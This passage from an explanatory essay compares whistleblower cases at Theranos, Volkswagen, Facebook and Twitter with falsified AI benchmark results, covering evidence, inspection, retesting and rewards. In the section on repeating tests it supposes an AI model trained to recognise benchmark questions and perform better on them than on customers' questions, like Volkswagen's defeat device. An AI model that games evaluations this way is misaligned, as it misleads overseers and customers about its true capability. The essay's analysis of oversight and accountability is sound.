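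After Shultz complained, Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets. Its lawyers surprised him at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign papers taking back what he had said, but he refused. The company spent more than $150,000 on a private investigator to watch him and Cheung, according to a court filing reported by CNN (2021). KQED reported that he and his family paid more than $400,000 in legal fees, and by 2025 Smith put the figure at nearly half a million. His parents said they would sell their house if they had to. Shultz also filed a claim for an SEC award in his early twenties, and about a decade later he still did not know whether he would get one.

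### Volkswagen's emissions software

American law limits car emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the official laboratory test, technicians drive the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software kept the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving.

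Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests almost by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The group expected the cars to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable gas analysers in the cars and drove them in cities, on motorways and up mountains. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

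Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them on rollers, so repeating the official test would never have caught the company. If an AI model was trained on a benchmark's questions, testing it on new questions is the equivalent of driving the cars on the road.

The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating, since a defect could also explain them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the excess emissions. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted it had installed software to cheat emissions tests.

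Volkswagen engineers questioned the software at a meeting in about 2006, according to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. A supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. German newspapers reported that Bosch, which supplied the engine-control software, warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using it this way would be illegal. They also reported that a Volkswagen technician raised the matter in 2011. No employee is publicly known to have told a regulator during those years.

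In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee finally told California officials that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road, although superiors had instructed staff not to reveal the software. The regulators already had most of the measurements they needed, but an insider could tell them that the difference was deliberate. Other employees were destroying evidence, and about 40 deleted documents, according to the statement of facts.

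After the scandal broke, Volkswagen promised employees below senior management that it would not dismiss them or sue them for damages if they came forward by the end of November 2015, and about 50 did. The promise could not protect anyone from prosecution. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in the United States and cooperated with investigators, but still received a 40-month prison sentence. An AI engineer who helps falsify a result and waits for outsiders to discover it might also cooperate too late to avoid punishment.

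The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back cars. In 2017, it agreed to pay a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook's research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on election misinformation. She could read much of other teams' research on the company's internal network, and before leaving in May 2021 she copied tens of thousands of pages. She gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September. By early October her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, and she had revealed her identity on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee.

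Her legal theory was that Facebook's statements to investors contradicted its own research. For example, Facebook said publicly that its software found well over 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but an internal document estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site.

Both figures could be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 38 before anyone complained. The software found 95% of the messages removed, but Facebook removed only 4% of those posted. A reader who took the first figure as a measure of success would be badly misled, as would a customer if an AI company published a model's accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Facebook replied that the best measure was how often users saw hate speech, which it put at about five views in every 10,000.

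The documents could also mislead. One internal slide stated that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook correctly pointed out that the survey behind the slide had found this only among girls who already had such problems. An insider who passes on a colleague's summary of a test should therefore check it against the data first, because an error like this gives the company an easy way to dismiss the rest of the disclosure.

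Facebook did not seriously dispute that the documents were real. Journalists at many news organisations examined them, and Congress received redacted copies. The company accused Haugen of misrepresenting the research, and stressed that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Holmes's lawyers likewise emphasised Cheung's junior position when they questioned her. Such objections give some reason to doubt a witness's account of what executives intended, but little reason to doubt a document that somebody else wrote.

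Haugen's disclosures had more effect on politics than on the legal question of whether Facebook had misled investors. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users. No SEC enforcement case is publicly known to have resulted from her complaints.

One difficulty was proving materiality, because it would be hard to show how much of the fall in Facebook's share price came from Frances Haugen's claims. The shares fell by about 5% on 4 October 2021, the day after her television interview, but Facebook's services also failed worldwide for about six hours that day and other technology shares fell too. An engineer who says a false benchmark score misled shareholders could face the same problem, since a launch usually brings a lot of other news.

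Haugen had already left her job when she came forward, and Facebook is not known to have sued her. Few insiders who copied so many documents could count on not being sued. Thakur and Cheung could report from what they had seen at work, and regulators then collected the records themselves.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker often called Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after teenagers had taken over the accounts of several famous people. He alleged that thousands of employees, about half the staff, had access to sensitive parts of the live service, and that about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated software.

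Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in his complaint that executives wanted him to give a board committee a misleadingly positive account of security in December 2021. He reported in early January 2022 that the committee may have received fraudulent information, and Twitter dismissed him later that month. In July he sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, and in August the Washington Post and CNN published them. He testified to the Senate in September. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

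Zatko made two main legal claims. He alleged that Twitter had never come close to complying with a 2011 FTC order that forbade it to mislead users about security. He also told the SEC that the company had misled investors about security and spam accounts.

Twitter told investors that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users were false or spam accounts, but it removed the spam accounts it had detected before counting those users. A site with 100 million accounts might remove 20 million known bots from its count in the same way. If 4% of the other 80 million were undetected bots, the company could correctly report 4%, although bots made up about 23% of all accounts. Twitter disclosed roughly how it defined the measure, which weakens the accusation of fraud. Zatko also offered less documentary evidence about spam than about security.

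Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of his agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion, added Zatko's allegations to his case. He completed the purchase at the original price in October 2022, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. No SEC enforcement case over them is publicly known.

Zatko lost his job but recovered better than most whistleblowers. According to press reports, Twitter paid him a settlement of about $7 million shortly before he filed his complaint. The agreement restricted what he could say publicly but allowed him to report to government agencies and testify to Congress. He later worked for the government as a cybersecurity official. An unknown 23-year-old laboratory worker could not expect a similar settlement or the same chance to testify in the Senate.

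### The four-point comparison

The five cases differ from each other, and from a false AI benchmark score, in what evidence an insider could present and who could check it.

| Case | Was there a legal testing standard? | Could a regulator inspect? | Could outsiders repeat the test? | Was a reward available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | Yes, for drug approval and manufacture | Yes, though the FDA gave notice | They could test the drugs but not see the raw data | Yes; Thakur received $48.6 million |
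| Theranos | Yes, for laboratories | Yes, without warning | Patients could get a second test elsewhere, but outsiders could not test the device freely | Possibly from the SEC; Shultz had received nothing by May 2025 |
| Volkswagen | Yes, for emissions | Yes | Yes, but only a different test exposed the fraud | Up to $10,000 under clean-air law; possibly more from the SEC |
| Facebook | No standard for most of the research | Only through an investigation | Mostly not, without internal data | Possibly from the SEC |
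| Twitter | A general FTC order on security, but no standard for counting spam | Yes, on security, under the FTC order | Mostly not | Possibly from the SEC |
| AI benchmark | Usually not | Rarely, except through an investigation or under the EU's AI Act | Often, if the model is public | Only if the score misled investors or government buyers |

**A legal standard** gave Thakur and Cheung something definite to report. Cheung did not have to prove that Theranos meant to deceive anyone, because a laboratory breaks its regulator's rules if it keeps testing patients after its machines fail their checks. An engineer whose company publishes only the best of ten evaluation runs usually has no such rule to cite. The closest equivalent is the EU's requirement to test the most powerful models with state-of-the-art methods, but which methods qualify is open to dispute.

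In 2009, after catching Ranbaxy falsifying data, the FDA stopped reviewing applications for drugs from one of the company's factories until Ranbaxy could prove that its data was genuine. Benchmark operators could adopt a similar rule without any new law. After a proven falsification, they could refuse to list a company's own scores until an external evaluator had reproduced them.

Inspection is most useful when an insider has told the inspectors what to look for. The best evidence is the FDA's two visits to the same Ranbaxy factory, 14 months apart. An inspector at an AI company would need even more help, because training data can run to trillions of words and the names of model versions may mean nothing to outsiders. An insider who identified the folder, the run number and the person who approved the results table would save the inspector months. Advance notice can also weaken an inspection.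 Ranbaxy had almost three months to prepare documents, and an AI company could delete an evaluation log in seconds.

AI's biggest advantage over these industries is that outsiders can more easily **repeat the test**. The West Virginia engineers needed cars, portable analysers and weeks of driving. Anyone with access to a public model can rerun many benchmarks in a day, often for a modest fee. But the Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on the same test the company used. An AI company could copy Volkswagen's method by training a model to recognise benchmark questions and work harder on them than on customers' questions.

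Whether a whistleblower can receive a reward depends on whose money the company took. Thakur could receive one because American government health programmes had paid for Ranbaxy's drugs. Rewards also come too late to pay for a lawyer at the start. Shultz faced legal bills years before he could have received any award.

The money may also matter less than these figures suggest. Thakur wrote to the FDA before he knew an award was possible, and Cheung and Shultz took their complaints to managers first. Still, a reward makes specialist lawyers more likely to take a case without upfront fees, which might have spared Thakur two years of dealing with the FDA alone.

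### Where the comparison fails

The falsehoods at Ranbaxy, Theranos and Volkswagen could physically harm people. One Theranos patient received a positive HIV result that two later tests contradicted, and another received a wrong result about her pregnancy. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's American cars would cause about 59 early deaths. A coding model that scores 60% instead of the advertised 70% will mostly waste customers' time and money, so regulators have less reason to hurry.

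Lower stakes also change how much an employee should be willing to risk. Shultz could reasonably think that stopping false medical results was worth several years of his life. That sacrifice is much harder to justify over a benchmark score inflated by ten points, particularly if an anonymous suggestion to an external evaluator would get the model retested.

Unlike a pill taken last year, a released model can still be checked, sometimes quickly. The public learned within days of Maverick's release, without help from an insider, that Meta had used a different version on Chatbot Arena. Volkswagen confessed 16 months after the road tests were published, and the FDA restricted Ranbaxy's imports more than three years after Thakur's first email. An AI company may replace a model several times in three years, so a correction that late would be of little use to customers.

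Retesting can't always expose a false score, though, because a company that offers a model only over the internet can change it without telling anyone, and the version that earned the advertised score may never have been public. A retest also can't show who knew about the falsification. The road tests showed that Volkswagen's cars polluted too much, but regulators still needed people at the company to explain why.

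Safety evaluations are much closer to the older cases. A falsified weapons test could contribute to deaths, and outsiders often can't repeat it, because the questions may be secret and the company may have tested a version without the public version's safeguards. An evaluator who finds such a result is more like Thakur than like a colleague who finds a false coding score. But Thakur could write to an agency with decades of experience in testing drugs and the power to keep them out of the country. No American agency has comparable power over AI models.
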